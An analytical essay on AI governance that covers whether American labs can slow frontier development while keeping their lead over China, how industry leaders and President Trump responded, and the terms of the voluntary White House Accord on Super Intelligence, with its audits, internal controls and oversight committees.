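Amodei's plan relies on America's lead over China, because American companies can slow down without Chinese ones only until the lead runs out. How long that takes is easy to work out. If the lead is L months and the Americans develop at a fraction v of the Chinese pace, it lasts

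**L / (1 − v) months.**

If the Americans had a six-month lead and worked at half China's pace, China would take a year to catch up. At three-quarters of China's pace, it would take two years. That would be enough time for a good deal of safety research, and possibly for an agreement with China, if people used it well.

This calculation may be too pessimistic. Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation, so slower American progress would also leave them with less to copy. The calculation may be too optimistic if Chinese companies are closer than the benchmarks suggest, or if they get more chips. To rely on it, the American government would need a good idea of how fast China was moving, which is hard to get when companies haven't released their latest models.

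Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. But the promise Altman matched was the one that hardly affects speed, because on-site evaluators don't slow training unless someone acts on what they find.

Mark Zuckerberg was less keen on an industry-wide slowdown. He implied that it wasn't needed and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Companies do sometimes delay without an agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic had just done. But a company does this when it sees a problem in its own model. It has much less reason to delay alone when the danger comes from everybody's models advancing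 faster than anyone can study them.

Other critics suspected the leading companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A limit on the pace of development does tend to keep companies in their current order, which benefits whoever is ahead. That is a reason to be careful about who sets the limit, but it doesn't tell us whether the danger is real.

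President Trump rejected the idea. By 14 September he had said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, according to Axios. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press. Without the government, companies would have to enforce any agreement on pace themselves, and a company that cheated would have little to fear.

### The White House Accord

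On the day of that vow, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Gan sets out what each company agreed to put in place:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
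- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't require anyone to publish audit results. The signatories left open whether these steps should later become law.

Nothing in the text limits or otherwise addresses how fast a company develops its models, which is probably why Zuckerberg and Trump could both sign it within weeks of dismissing a slowdown. Gan's calculations suggest that audits like these would reduce the danger without slowing the race.

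Some signatories had also already adopted or promised parts of the accord. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave a board committee oversight of safety decisions, and Anthropic had promised outside reviews of its risk reports in February. Both had let outside groups test their models for years. A company that already did most of this gives up very little by signing, though the accord may require more of companies that had done less.

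The meetings on standards could be the most useful part if the companies use them to agree on when a model is too dangerous to keep training. But competitors who jointly decide to slow down their products can violate competition law, and Gan notes that even the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Under US guidance, joint standards are judged case by case, weighing their benefits against harm to competition, so an agreement about safety would be more likely to be allowed than one about prices or output.

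Audits could also bring part of Anthropic's policy into effect. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards, and to delay if necessary, once it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models is being careful. Credible external audits are about the best evidence it could get, but the auditors would have to share their findings with competitors, which the accord doesn't require. No Chinese developer has signed the accord either, so one careless Chinese company with a highly capable model would be enough to release Anthropic from its promise.
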